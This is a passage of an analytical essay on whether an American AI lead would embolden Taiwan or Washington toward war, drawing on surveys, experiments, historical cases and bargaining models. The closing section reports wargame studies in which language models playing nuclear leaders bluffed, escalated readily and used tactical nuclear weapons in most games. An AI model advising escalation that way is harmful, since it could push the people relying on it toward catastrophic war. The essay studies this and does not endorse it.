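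By then Niou had also organized a workshop to design a regular survey on these questions. The survey first ran in December 2002, according to Duke University's *Taiwan National Security Survey*, and the latest wave reached 1,242 people between September 19 and 24, 2025. The questionnaire, Duke University's *2025 Taiwan National Security Studies Survey* (2025), uses two questions to separate the wish for independence from the fear of war. Interviewers ask whether the respondent supports independence if a declaration leads China to attack, and then whether he or she supports it if China does not attack. Pacific Forum (2019) reported that almost 60 percent opposed independence if it led China to attack. About half expected Beijing to attack after a declaration, up from 41 percent in 2017.

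*Conditional Preference in the Taiwan Strait*, a University of Chicago thesis by Sun, sorts respondents to the Duke survey by their answers to the paired questions. In a sample of about 1,240, 37 percent supported independence unconditionally, 40 percent supported it only if peace could be maintained, and 23 percent did not support it in either case. Sun also breaks down these views by what respondents expect China and the United States to do.

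| What the respondent expects | Independence even if China attacks | Only if China does not attack | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would not attack after a declaration | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| China would attack after a declaration | 22% | 47% | 30% |
| The US would defend Taiwan | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Neutral on whether the US would defend Taiwan | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Unconditional support differs by 47 points between people who expect an attack and people who don't, but by only 12 points between people with different expectations of the United States. This fits the invented example of Taipei's choice, in which the chance of an attack mattered more than the chance of rescue. An AI lead would then embolden Taiwanese voters mainly by persuading them that Beijing would not dare to attack.

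Neither gap proves cause and effect. Someone who strongly wants independence may convince himself that China is bluffing. Party loyalty also shapes views of the United States. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *The Risks of Ambiguity* reports that 60.2 percent of DPP supporters considered the United States credible, against 17.9 percent of KMT supporters.

Sun's regressions partly deal with this by controlling for party, identity, age and other differences. In 2024, people who expected an American defense had roughly half the odds of opposing independence altogether rather than supporting it unconditionally. But this expectation did not distinguish people who would accept a war for independence from those who wanted it only in peace. The same was true in four of the five earlier years Sun examined. These results are only partly reassuring. Voters who insist on peace are not very dangerous,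 but the regressions also hold constant whether people expect a Chinese attack, so they leave out any boldness that comes from thinking American strength has made an attack unlikely.

The finding most relevant to an AI lead concerns military power. According to his university, UNLV, the political scientist Austin Horng-En Wang and colleagues analyzed 14 survey waves from 2002 to 2022, with 16,494 respondents. Many more people came to see themselves as Taiwanese over those years, but views on independence and unification stayed about the same. The researchers attribute this to people's beliefs about the relative military strength of the United States, China and Taiwan. If they are right, a lasting change in those beliefs could lead some people who now hold back out of fear to support independence.

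### Experiments with American support

A survey cannot isolate the effect of trusting the United States, because people who trust it differ from people who do not in too many other ways. Researchers address this with experiments, in which they give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers.

In late October and early November 2020, researchers in Taiwan recruited 600 people online. One group saw a map with American military aircraft in or around Taiwan's air defense zone, a second group saw the same map with Chinese aircraft, and a third saw no foreign aircraft. Support for independence was 9.7 percentage points higher in the group that saw American aircraft than in the group that saw none. The group that saw American aircraft also thought US troops were slightly more likely to help, by 0.32 points on a six-point scale. Seeing Chinese aircraft did not measurably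 reduce support for independence.

A ten-point effect would be large in Taiwanese politics, but this estimate is imprecise. With roughly 200 people in each group, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, and nobody checked whether it lasted. The study counted people who wanted to keep the status quo for now and move toward independence later, and those people were not asking for a declaration of independence. The researchers also estimated that greater expectation of American help accounted for only 13 percent of the effect, or little more than one point. The rest may have come from friendliness toward the United States or excitement at seeing its planes.

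Johnston, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity*, ran two experiments on random samples of the Taiwanese population. In November 2019 they asked people to imagine that China had attacked, varying whether Taiwan had declared independence and whether the United States stayed neutral, hesitated or came to Taiwan's defense. Respondents were more willing to fight when American help was more certain, and less willing when Taiwan had declared independence.

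The second experiment, in November 2020, measured support for independence. When US military support went from ambiguous to certain, the share of people likely to support independence if China used force rose from about 39 to about 47 percent, and the share "very likely" to support it rose from 15 to 20 percent. Johnston and colleagues take this as evidence for both sides of the argument over strategic clarity, because a firm promise strengthened the will to resist but also made independence more popular.

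Son and Lee (2024), in *The Impacts of US Foreign Policy on Taiwanese Public Support for Independence*, studied Chinese coercion and Chinese attack separately. A press release from one of their universities, Incheon National University's *Revealing How U.S. Foreign Policy Affects Taiwanese Public Support for Independence* (2026), describes the design. The researchers presented six scenarios to 900 Taiwanese. In each, China either coerced Taiwan with a military build-up or attacked it, and Washington either promised to defend the island, abandoned it or stayed ambiguous. Under coercion, a promise of defense raised support for independence and abandonment lowered it. Under attack, Son and Lee found that few people supported formal independence whatever Washington did. Most respondents preferred the status quo in both situations, 73 percent under coercion and 68 percent under attack.

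The press release also reports that, after military strikes, support for independence was highest when the United States stayed ambiguous. This is a stranger result, but the groups were too small for me to read much into it.

 If the researchers split their sample evenly, each scenario had only about 150 respondents, so a modest difference between two scenarios could be chance.

Johnston and colleagues found that support for independence rose when US help was certain, even if China used force, while Son and Lee found an effect only under coercion short of an attack. The difference may come from how the survey questions were worded, since a person can be "somewhat likely" to support independence and still pick the status quo from a list. Coercion matters more for emboldenment, because a bold move that causes a war has to come before the war. Taiwan already lives under military coercion, and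 both teams found that firmer US support made independence more popular under those conditions.

Actual American promises have had less predictable effects. President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and T. Y. Wang and colleagues interviewed the same Taiwanese citizens before and after some of these remarks. The pledges increased confidence in American protection, according to Illinois State University's summary of their work. But overall confidence fell between 2021 and 2022, mainly because supporters of independence lost faith after Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States sent weapons but no troops. *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, from Stanford's APARC, reports that confidence fell again, by about ten points, after Donald Trump's election. American military strength had hardly changed in either period. Taiwanese voters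 seem to have been judging whether Washington was willing to fight, and better AI would not necessarily reassure them about that.

In *Dispatch from Taiwan* (Lee 2023), James Lee doubts that uncertainty about the United States restrains Taiwan at all. He discusses a survey in which 43 percent of respondents expected the United States to intervene even if Taiwan had changed the status quo first. If doubt about American help kept people from declaring independence, he reasons, most Taiwanese would want independence but expect no help after declaring it. Instead, many expected help and still preferred the status quo.

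This is good evidence against the idea that Taiwanese voters are eager to declare independence and only American ambiguity stops them. It is weaker evidence that US support has no effect, because a promise could move eight people in a hundred, as in the 2020 experiment, without changing what the majority prefers. The preference for the status quo also depends partly on fear of China, as the conditional questions show. Wang (2025) used 20 years of survey data in *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity* and still considers ambiguity crucial to peace in the strait, although he thinks it needs adjusting.

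Voters would also be less ready to fight a war that their own government had provoked. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that 72.5 percent would fight if China used force to impose unification, but 62.7 percent would if China attacked after Taiwan declared independence. American help may matter less to this readiness than the 2019 experiment suggests. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that in the January 2026 survey, 58.7 percent would resist "at all costs" without US forces and 56.5 percent with them, a difference within the margin of error. But the same respondents answered about both situations, and those who had just said they would resist alone may have wanted to seem consistent.

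### Confidence without a demand for independence

Many Taiwanese already think the United States is militarily stronger than China. *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, by Kafura, Jin and colleagues, compares a survey of 2,148 Americans in July 2025 with one of 1,298 Taiwanese that August. Sixty percent of Taiwanese and 53 percent of Americans thought the United States was militarily stronger, while only 9 percent of Taiwanese thought China was.

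Yet only 16 percent of Taiwanese wanted their government to move toward independence at the risk of war. Even if all of them believed in American military superiority, at least 73 percent of everyone who held that belief did not want to take that risk, so confidence in American military strength is not enough by itself. An AI lead might still increase support for taking the risk if it persuaded people that the United States would win quickly, since people can believe one side is stronger and still expect a terrible war.

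Americans were more than twice as willing to take the risk, with 35 percent saying Taiwan should move toward independence even if this might provoke a war with China. This may reflect reverse moral hazard, in which Americans accept more risk because most of the harm would fall on Taiwan. But many Americans know little about the island and may have been expressing sympathy for a democracy. Only 43 percent of Americans favored sending troops if China invaded, while 51 percent of Taiwanese expected the US to send them. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found Americans split 47 to 47 percent on using the US Navy to break a blockade. Some Taiwanese are therefore counting on help that the American public may not support.

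Symbolic gains are popular in Taiwan when their risks aren't mentioned. In the same 2025 survey, 72 percent of Taiwanese wanted the United States to recognize Taiwan as an independent country, but their version of the question left out the warning about conflict with China that appeared in the American version. If a US lead in AI made that warning seem outdated, a president in Taipei might find it easier to ask Washington for recognition than to propose a declaration of independence at home.

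### What a president can do alone

James Lee explains that in Taiwan, declaring independence usually means a formal legal change, such as writing independence into the constitution or renaming the country the Republic of Taiwan. A quarter of the legislature must propose a constitutional amendment. At least three quarters of the members must then attend the vote, and three quarters of those present must approve. After six months' public notice, more than half of all eligible voters must vote yes in a referendum, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A change to the national territory requires the same steps.

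The legislature has 113 seats, so 29 members can block an amendment by staying away. The KMT won 52 seats in the 2024 election. The referendum is harder, since it needs nearly 10 million votes and no presidential candidate has ever won more than about 8.2 million. In 2022 Taiwan held the only referendum so far under these rules, on lowering the voting age to 18. No legislator had voted against the proposal, and more people voted for it than against it, but it failed because it got about 5.6 million votes in favor and needed 9.6 million.

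An eight- or ten-point rise in support for independence would not overcome these obstacles. The more realistic danger is that a president acts without an amendment, by describing Taiwan's status in new words, renaming state companies, seeking official visits from abroad or promoting a referendum that stops short of independence. Beijing has treated some of these acts as steps toward secession, and its Anti-Secession Law allows it to do so. For such acts, the president's judgment about American support matters more than the average voter's.

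### Chen Shui-bian and George W. Bush

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in April 2001, when an ABC interviewer asked President George W. Bush whether the United States had an obligation to defend Taiwan. Bush said yes, and that he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. Later that day he told CNN that a declaration of independence was not part of the one-China policy, but his promise was still the strongest a president had made to Taiwan since the defense treaty lapsed. That week his administration also offered Taipei destroyers, submarine-hunting aircraft and eight submarines.

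Chen Shui-bian responded cautiously to Bush's pledge at first. In his inaugural address in May 2000, he had promised not to declare independence, change the country's name or hold a referendum on its status, provided that Beijing did not intend to use force. He kept that promise after Bush's pledge, and in May 2002, more than a year later, he invited China's leader, Jiang Zemin, to talk over tea on an islet near the Chinese coast.

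Chen's tone changed that summer. On July 21, the day he took over as chairman of the DPP, the Pacific state of Nauru switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing. On August 3 Chen told a meeting of overseas Taiwanese that there was "one country on each side" of the strait and spoke in favor of a referendum law. The Bush administration repeated that it did not support independence. Chen sent Tsai Ing-wen, then his minister for China policy, to Washington to explain that his policy had not changed.

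Chen went further as the March 2004 election approached. In September 2003 he called for a new constitution by 2006. In late October he stopped in New York, where the US government gave him more freedom than usual to appear in public. The head of the American Institute in Taiwan, which handles unofficial US relations with Taiwan, told his supporters there that Bush was his "secret guardian angel". A month later the legislature passed a referendum law, which let the president call a vote if an outside threat endangered Taiwan's sovereignty. Chen announced that he would use this power to hold a vote on China's missiles on election day.

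Bush said on December 9, 2003, with Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao beside him in the Oval Office, that he opposed any unilateral decision by China or Taiwan to change the status quo, and that Chen's words and actions suggested he might be willing to make one. Chen kept the referendum but softened it. The final questions asked whether Taiwan should buy more missile defenses if China kept its missiles in place, and whether it should open talks with Beijing. Both failed because turnout was about 45 percent and the law required 50. Chen won the election by about 30,000 votes, and in his second inaugural address he promised to keep sovereignty and territory out of his constitutional reforms.

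Some of this looks like emboldenment. Chen's New York stop came shortly before the referendum plan, and a politician who hears that the American president is his guardian angel may well conclude that he has room to maneuver. The rebuke also had some effect, which suggests Chen cared what Washington would tolerate.

But domestic politics explains the timing better than US support does. Chen had won in 2000 with 39 percent of the vote because his opponents were divided, and in 2003 they agreed to run together. He trailed in the polls and needed an issue that would bring out DPP voters. If US support had been the main cause, we would expect Chen to have been bolder in 2001 and quieter after 2003. Instead, in 2007, when relations with Washington were poor, he promoted a referendum on joining the United Nations under the name Taiwan. American officials publicly opposed the referendum, and it failed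 in 2008, again for lack of turnout. Johnston and colleagues describe the episode as a near-crisis.

American backing probably affected how far Chen thought he could go, while elections and quarrels with Beijing determined when he tried. The case doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because too much else changed at once to isolate the effect of Bush's pledge. Bush made it after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, and by late 2003 he had a war in Iraq and wanted China's help with North Korea.

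### Lee, Tsai and Lai

Chen's predecessor, Lee Teng-hui, became bolder after American support seemed to weaken. In June 1998 President Clinton said in Shanghai that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, "two Chinas", or Taiwan's membership in organizations that require statehood. That summer Lee set up a group to study how to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty. In July 1999 he told German radio that Taiwan and China had a "special state-to-state" relationship. Beijing canceled a visit by its senior negotiator and sent fighter jets closer to the middle of the strait. Washington reaffirmed its one-China policy, and Lee's government said it would not amend the constitution.

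Lee's motive resembles the Ottoman ministers' fear of abandonment more than moral hazard. He wanted to establish Taiwan's status before talks in which Beijing might define it for him, with apparent American agreement. Confidence in US protection may also have played some part, since Clinton had sent two aircraft carrier groups during the 1996 crisis. But anyone judging by the latest American statement would have expected Lee to be cautious.

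The strongest evidence that US support does not automatically embolden Taipei is Tsai Ing-wen's presidency, from 2016 to 2024. She spoke by phone with Trump before he took office, and in 2019 his administration approved the sale of 66 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Biden repeatedly said that he would defend Taiwan, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited in 2022. Tsai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) also held a majority in the legislature for all but her last few months in office. Yet she did not try to change the country's name or territory. When independence groups held a large rally in 2018, the DPP told its officials and candidates to stay away. Tsai said that Taiwan was already independent and had no need to declare it. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwanese Preference for Status Quo Remains Constant Even as Views Harden* (2021) noted that her steady approach to the strait was widely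 recognized in Washington.

US support may have grown partly because Tsai was cautious. During her first campaign for president, in 2011, an American official told the *Financial Times* that the administration doubted her ability to keep relations with China stable. She lost that election, and before the next one she went to Washington and promised to maintain the status quo. Her record therefore shows that a cautious leader can receive much more support without becoming reckless. It is weaker evidence of how a leader would act if they wanted to change Taiwan's status and gained confidence from American technology without having to earn Washington's trust.

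Lai Ching-te once seemed like a leader who might push for formal independence if US support grew. As premier in 2017 he called himself a political worker for Taiwan independence, which alarmed Washington as well as Beijing, according to James Lee. By 2023 he had adopted Tsai Ing-wen's position that Taiwan is already a sovereign country and need not declare independence. As president he has been blunter than she was, calling China a "foreign hostile force" in March 2025. But many Taiwanese were losing confidence in the United States at the time, so stronger American support is unlikely to explain his bluntness. His party also lacks a majority in the legislature, so it could propose a constitutional change but could not pass one.

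President Lai Ching-te's main dispute with the legislature has been over defense. In November 2025 he proposed a special budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about US$39 billion, to spend over eight years on missiles, air defense, drones and AI-assisted command systems. The opposition parties, which together hold a majority, objected that the plan gave the government too much money with too little detail. By March 2026 the legislature had stalled the bill for months (Taipei Times, 2026).

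Buying weapons does not change Taiwan's status, and a government that asks for so much money is evidently not relying on the Americans to do all the fighting. Among voters, the greater danger may be that they rely on American AI instead of paying for Taiwan's own defense. In the January 2026 survey, 53.5 percent thought Taiwan should raise defense spending to 3 percent of its national income. But Stanford's APARC reports that support for higher spending drops sharply when pollsters mention higher taxes, especially if the increase seems to result from American pressure.

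## Overconfidence: when belief in a technological edge leads to war

Overconfidence means rating one's chances higher than the evidence warrants. Both Taiwanese voters and American presidents may be overconfident about American AI's ability to protect Taiwan. If the evidence supports a 70 percent chance that the United States would win a war over Taiwan, a president who believes the chance is 90 percent is overconfident, even if he goes on to win. Losing would not prove overconfidence either, because a president who correctly put his chances at 70 percent would still lose three such wars in ten.

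Bluffing differs from overconfidence because a president who bluffs knows his real chances. He might privately put them at 60 percent but tell Beijing 90 to get better terms. Outsiders find it hard to tell bluffing, overconfidence and well-founded confidence apart. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States leads China and will keep doing so. A president could say this because he is well informed, because he is overconfident, or because he wants to convince Xi Jinping despite his own doubts.

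### How disagreement about strength can rule out a deal

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end when fighting brings them to agree. At the outset each side expects to do well, so neither gives way. On this account, a large imbalance is fairly safe as long as both sides recognize it, because the weaker side knows it must yield.

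The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why even optimistic governments fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on whatever settlement the war would have produced. An explanation of war therefore has to show both why a government found war attractive and why the two sides could not find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. Political scientists call the set of such settlements the bargaining range.

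Suppose everything in dispute over Taiwan is worth 100, and each side would lose 20 by fighting a war, whoever wins. The two sides could instead divide the 100 in a settlement, where a larger US share might mean more weapons for Taiwan, more official contact or more room for Taipei in international bodies. If both sides put the US chance of winning a war at 60 percent, Washington expects 40 from fighting (60 percent of 100, minus 20), so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40. Beijing expects 20 (40 percent of 100, minus 20), so it prefers any settlement that gives the US less than 80. Both sides therefore prefer any US share between 40 and 80 to war.

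Now suppose AI convinces Washington that it has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, while Beijing, unconvinced, puts Washington's chance at 45 percent. Washington expects 90 minus the war's cost of 20, so it will accept no less than 70 in a deal. Beijing expects 55 minus 20, or 35, so it will concede at most 65 of the 100 at stake, and no deal satisfies both. If Beijing also came to believe that Washington's chance was 90 percent, a deal would be possible again, but on worse terms for Beijing.

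| Washington's estimate of a US victory | Beijing's estimate of a US victory | Least Washington accepts | Most Beijing concedes | US shares that avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 80 | 40 to 80 |
| 90% | 45% | 70 | 65 | none |
| 90% | 90% | 70 | 100 | 70 to 100 |
| 60% | 90% | 40 | 100 | 40 to 100 |

In this model, a lead is dangerous only when the two sides disagree about it and each rates its own chances higher than the other side rates them. When Beijing overrates the Americans, as in the bottom row, there are more peaceful settlements than before.

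The disagreement also has to be large, because a deal disappears only when the two estimates differ by more than the combined cost of war, which here is 40 points. AI might lower that threshold. If drones and better targeting cut the American cost from 20 to 5, a difference of more than 25 points is enough. Suppose Washington puts the chance of an American victory at 80 percent and Beijing puts it at 50. At the original costs, they can still agree on a deal between 60 and 70. At the lower cost, Washington wants at least 75, and Beijing will still concede no more than 70. An AI lead could therefore make Washington more optimistic and also make that optimism more likely to lead to war.

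This can happen even if Washington is right. If the true chance of a US victory is 90 percent, Washington has judged correctly and Beijing is overconfident, but they still have no deal. Proof that American confidence was fully justified would therefore not refute the argument about emboldenment.

War in this example requires Washington to want more than it has. Suppose the present arrangement gives the US a share of 60 and Beijing 40. Beijing expects only 35 from a war, so it has no reason to attack. If Washington wanted only to preserve the arrangement, it would have no reason to attack either, however highly it rated its chances. The war happens because Washington sees its chances rise to 90 percent and decides that 60 is no longer enough.

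Taiwan's status may also be hard to divide. Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he finds this less convincing than his other explanations, because governments can usually make side-payments or trade one issue for another. Governments can increase or reduce arms sales, patrols and official visits, but formal sovereignty is much harder to split.

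### Why the two sides cannot simply compare notes

Two rational governments with different estimates ought to be able to talk. Each would learn something from the other, and their estimates would move closer together. Fearon argues that they fail to do this because each has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and each has a reason to misrepresent that information to get a better deal. (His other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to behave well later.)

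In an extension of the earlier example, the US share is 60 and Washington demands 75, claiming that AI has raised its chance of victory to 90 percent. If the claim is true, Washington expects 70 from a war and will fight rather than stay at 60. If its real chance is 60 percent, it expects only 40 from a war and will back down. Beijing can't tell whether Washington is bluffing. If Beijing gives in, it gets 25. If it refuses, it gets 40 if Washington is bluffing and minus 10 if the claim is true.

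On these figures, Beijing should refuse whenever it puts the chance that the claim is true below 30 percent. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, and that is a fair reading of the evidence, it refuses, and one time in five it ends up at war with a government that was telling the truth. Nobody has been overconfident or foolish in that case. Beijing rejected a true claim because a bluffing government would have said the same thing.

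An American president can claim superiority in AI whether or not the US has it, so Beijing learns little from the claim. Announcing a lead may therefore raise confidence in Washington and Taipei without lowering it in Beijing, which limits what a president can achieve by talking about AI.

### Why an AI lead is hard to measure

During the Cold War, American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs, but AI leaves them less to count. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Perry World House and RAND, 2025) that AI progress is embedded in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders have trouble seeing it. A foreign analyst can still estimate how many chips a country owns, but can learn little from that estimate about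 how well the country's navy has learned to use them.

Tests give only a rough idea of an AI system's military value. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, not rigorous and often inaccurate. In war, an enemy also tries to make the system fail. A system that correctly identifies 95 percent of ships in trials would misidentify 10 out of 200 in a crowded strait, even if the Chinese navy did nothing to disguise its ships. Once the navy disguises them, the trial result may no longer be a good guide to the system's accuracy.

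The largest claims, such as that AI could neutralize an enemy's nuclear deterrent, are the hardest to check. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nobody could test a strike on a rival's nuclear forces in the real world, and that the defender could respond with decoys, randomized movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. A president would have to rely on a simulation, which would include only the countermeasures its designers had thought of.

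Secrecy makes the estimates diverge further, because each side knows things about its own systems that the other does not. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might even enter a confrontation without knowing that a covert cyberattack had already compromised its systems. If American hackers had found a way to blind Chinese air defenses, Washington's estimate of 90 percent could be accurate even though Beijing sincerely believed its own estimate of 45 percent.

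Washington could correct Beijing's mistake by demonstrating the attack, but Chinese engineers would then repair the flaw and end the advantage. Washington faces this problem to the extent that its AI lead rests on surprise. Some AI systems are more like an aircraft carrier, which is just as useful after a rival has seen it up close. A navy could fly a large drone swarm in a public exercise and reveal only part of what makes it effective.

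American knowledge of China's systems has gaps too. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the US government to prioritize gathering intelligence on Chinese military AI and comparing the two militaries' capabilities.

Uncertainty about who is ahead becomes dangerous when each government settles its doubts in its own favor. Two cautious governments with poor information might each assume that the other was ahead, and neither would then take risks. But the officials who brief the president on a military program also run it, and their careers and budgets depend on its promise. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, and think this makes an attack to stop it less likely. The same habit would plausibly make Beijing slow to believe in a real American advantage.

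### Could AI improve the estimates?

Kreps draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. She agrees that states miscalculate when they cannot see each other's capabilities, citing the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But she thinks the remedy is to get through the period of uncertainty quickly. She defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields, and expects it to be most useful for forecasting. Before ordering a blockade, a government could use it to predict the economic damage, the rival's reaction and how the crisis might spread. If rivals used similar tools, their expectations would converge, and fewer crises would escalate by mistake.

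Others share some of this hope. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, blames the worst strategic catastrophes on overconfidence in simple models of how a war will go. It suggests that AI could help leaders recognize situations that tend to get out of control. If an AI adviser produced 50 plausible ways for a war over Taiwan to go wrong, a president who had imagined only one successful scenario might well become more cautious.

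The bargaining example supports Kreps when AI corrects an error in the optimist's estimate. Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 90 percent and Beijing puts Washington's chance at 45. If a good forecasting system lowers Washington's estimate to 65, the smallest share Washington will accept falls from 70 to 45, and a deal becomes possible again. But better information on one side can also remove a deal. If Washington starts at 60 percent and Beijing is again at 45, any share for Washington from 40 to 65 satisfies both. If the system then correctly raises Washington's estimate to 90 percent, Washington's minimum rises to 70, which is more than Beijing will accept.

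Kreps's argument therefore depends heavily on governments sharing information. She assumes they will be open enough to see each other's published evaluations, scale of computing and similar indicators, and she proposes that states build separate simulation platforms with common protocols. She acknowledges that a country that opens up may lose out to one that does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. The leader in AI has a similar reason to keep its best forecasts to itself. A large US lead would make it more likely that only one of the two governments had the better estimate.

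Rapid development could also make AI systems harder to judge. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety. He notes that outside testers often had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. With less testing, a government would have less evidence for deciding how far to trust a system's advice, even as the system became more capable.

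### Confident players in a wargame

The bargaining model explains how confidence could lead to war between governments that reason well. Psychologists have a simpler explanation, that people tend to overrate themselves. In a 2006 experiment, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues had people play the leaders of rival countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, the players predicted where they would rank among 200 participants, with 1 as the best.

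Players who went on to start wars had ranked themselves 60th on average, while those who avoided war had ranked themselves 75th. An accurate group would average about 100, so even the peaceful players overestimated themselves by about 25 places, and those who started wars did so by about 40. Players with higher expectations tended to do worse. Men were more overconfident than women, but among players of the same sex, testosterone levels did not predict how well they expected to do.

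This is decent evidence that overconfidence and attacking are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, since the researchers did not assign confidence at random. Aggressive people may both think highly of themselves and enjoy attacking. The confident players' poor results are also ambiguous, because they fought more, and losses from fighting could have lowered their scores even if they had judged their own skill accurately. Finally, the players were confident in themselves, whereas a president would be confident in a technology that other people had built and tested.

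A closer experiment would give half the players, chosen at random, a new weapon of uncertain value and record their estimates and attacks. If the players with the new weapon attacked more often than its real value justified, that would directly support the fear about AI.

### New weapons and easy victories

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that aggressors often start wars because they have a theory of quick and easy victory, frequently based in part on a new technology. His examples run from Germany in 1914 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He worries that AI will lend itself especially well to such theories, since it speeds up war and might seem to offer a way to strike an enemy's leaders at the outset.

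Germany's 1914 plan relied on railways to defeat France in weeks and then turn its armies on Russia. Brookings attributes the plan to overconfidence. It failed partly because the French used their own railways to move troops to the Marne. But it is less clear that German leaders expected an easy war. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had warned the Kaiser years before that a war with France would be long and exhausting. He and other generals also feared that Russia would be too strong to fight once it finished rearming, around 1917. Those fears could have led them to fight early even if they doubted they would win, and to choose a quick plan because they dreaded a long war. The case only partly supports O'Hanlon's argument.

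Iraq in 2003 is a better example and involves American technology more directly. The Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would produce "shock and awe" and a rapid collapse, and they largely did. The invasion began on March 20, and Baghdad fell on April 9. American troops stayed for more than eight years, and about 4,500 of them died. The administration had correctly judged how the technology would perform against the Iraqi army, but not what would follow. Even here, technology was only part of the cause. The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the belief that Iraq possessed banned weapons also weighed heavily in the decision.

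An AI lead would encourage the same mistake over Taiwan. Officials might correctly predict that American systems could find and sink a Chinese invasion fleet in days, yet still be badly overconfident about the war, because China is a nuclear power that could rebuild its fleet and refuse to stop fighting.

The Gulf War of 1991 is the best-known counterexample. After Iraq seized Kuwait, a coalition led by the United States bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then routed them on the ground in about 100 hours. Stealth aircraft, guided bombs and satellite navigation gave the Americans an advantage at least as large as advocates of these technologies had claimed. Many Americans had feared thousands of deaths, but about 150 US troops died in combat. Washington went to war even though it was, if anything, underconfident.

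Saddam Hussein seems to have been the one who misjudged the balance. In July 1990 he had told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He may also have thought a retreat from Kuwait would endanger his hold on power, so his estimate of the war was probably not his only reason for staying. Still, the case resembles the version of the bargaining example in which the stronger side judges its strength correctly and the weaker side does not believe it. Iraq learned what the new American weapons could do by losing the war, because nobody had seen them work together on that scale before.

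The two wars also had different aims. In 1991 the coalition wanted to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped once it had. In 2003 Washington wanted a new government in Baghdad. Sinking an invasion fleet is closer to the aim of 1991, and forcing Beijing to accept an independent Taiwan is closer to that of 2003. A president with good reason to believe that US technology could sink the fleet could be encouraged to try to force Beijing to accept Taiwan's independence as well.

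Brookings concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen, but nearly all its examples are failures, so it is hard to say how often faith in a new weapon misleads governments. If ten governments with new weapons each went to war knowing they had a 70 percent chance of winning, three would lose on average. A historian who studied only those three would find confident leaders, new weapons and defeat every time, even though all ten governments had estimated their chances correctly.

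Estimating how much belief in a new weapon raises the risk of war would also require looking at governments that held this belief and stayed at peace. If, hypothetically, 40 governments held it and 10 attacked, an essay about the four whose attacks failed would leave out the other 36. No one has a full count of the real cases. O'Hanlon's examples show that belief in a technological edge can contribute to a disastrous war, but not how much it raises the risk. His practical warning that a partial advantage in AI will not make a quick victory predictable holds up well whether the added risk is large or small, because a single misjudgment by a leader can lead to such a war.

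### AI advisers in crisis games

AI could make a government bolder by giving it aggressive advice, as well as by giving it confidence in its weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

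The models threatened and bluffed readily. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 percent of the games. Payne also found that behavior depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a deadline, winning 75 percent of them, and lost every game without one. A president who told such a system that time was short might get bolder advice.

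Other researchers doubt that the aggression comes from the models themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and the AI players avoided war. They avoided it again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favor. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. In this small test, an ambitious goal emboldened the AI players and a military advantage did not. League and Dawson cannot say what caused the difference from Payne's results, because they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, while Payne used a menu.

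A government's choice of model also seems to matter. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models in those tests acted most aggressively when they played the United States. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a US-China crisis, and according to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive. All of these models are older than those available to governments in December 2026.

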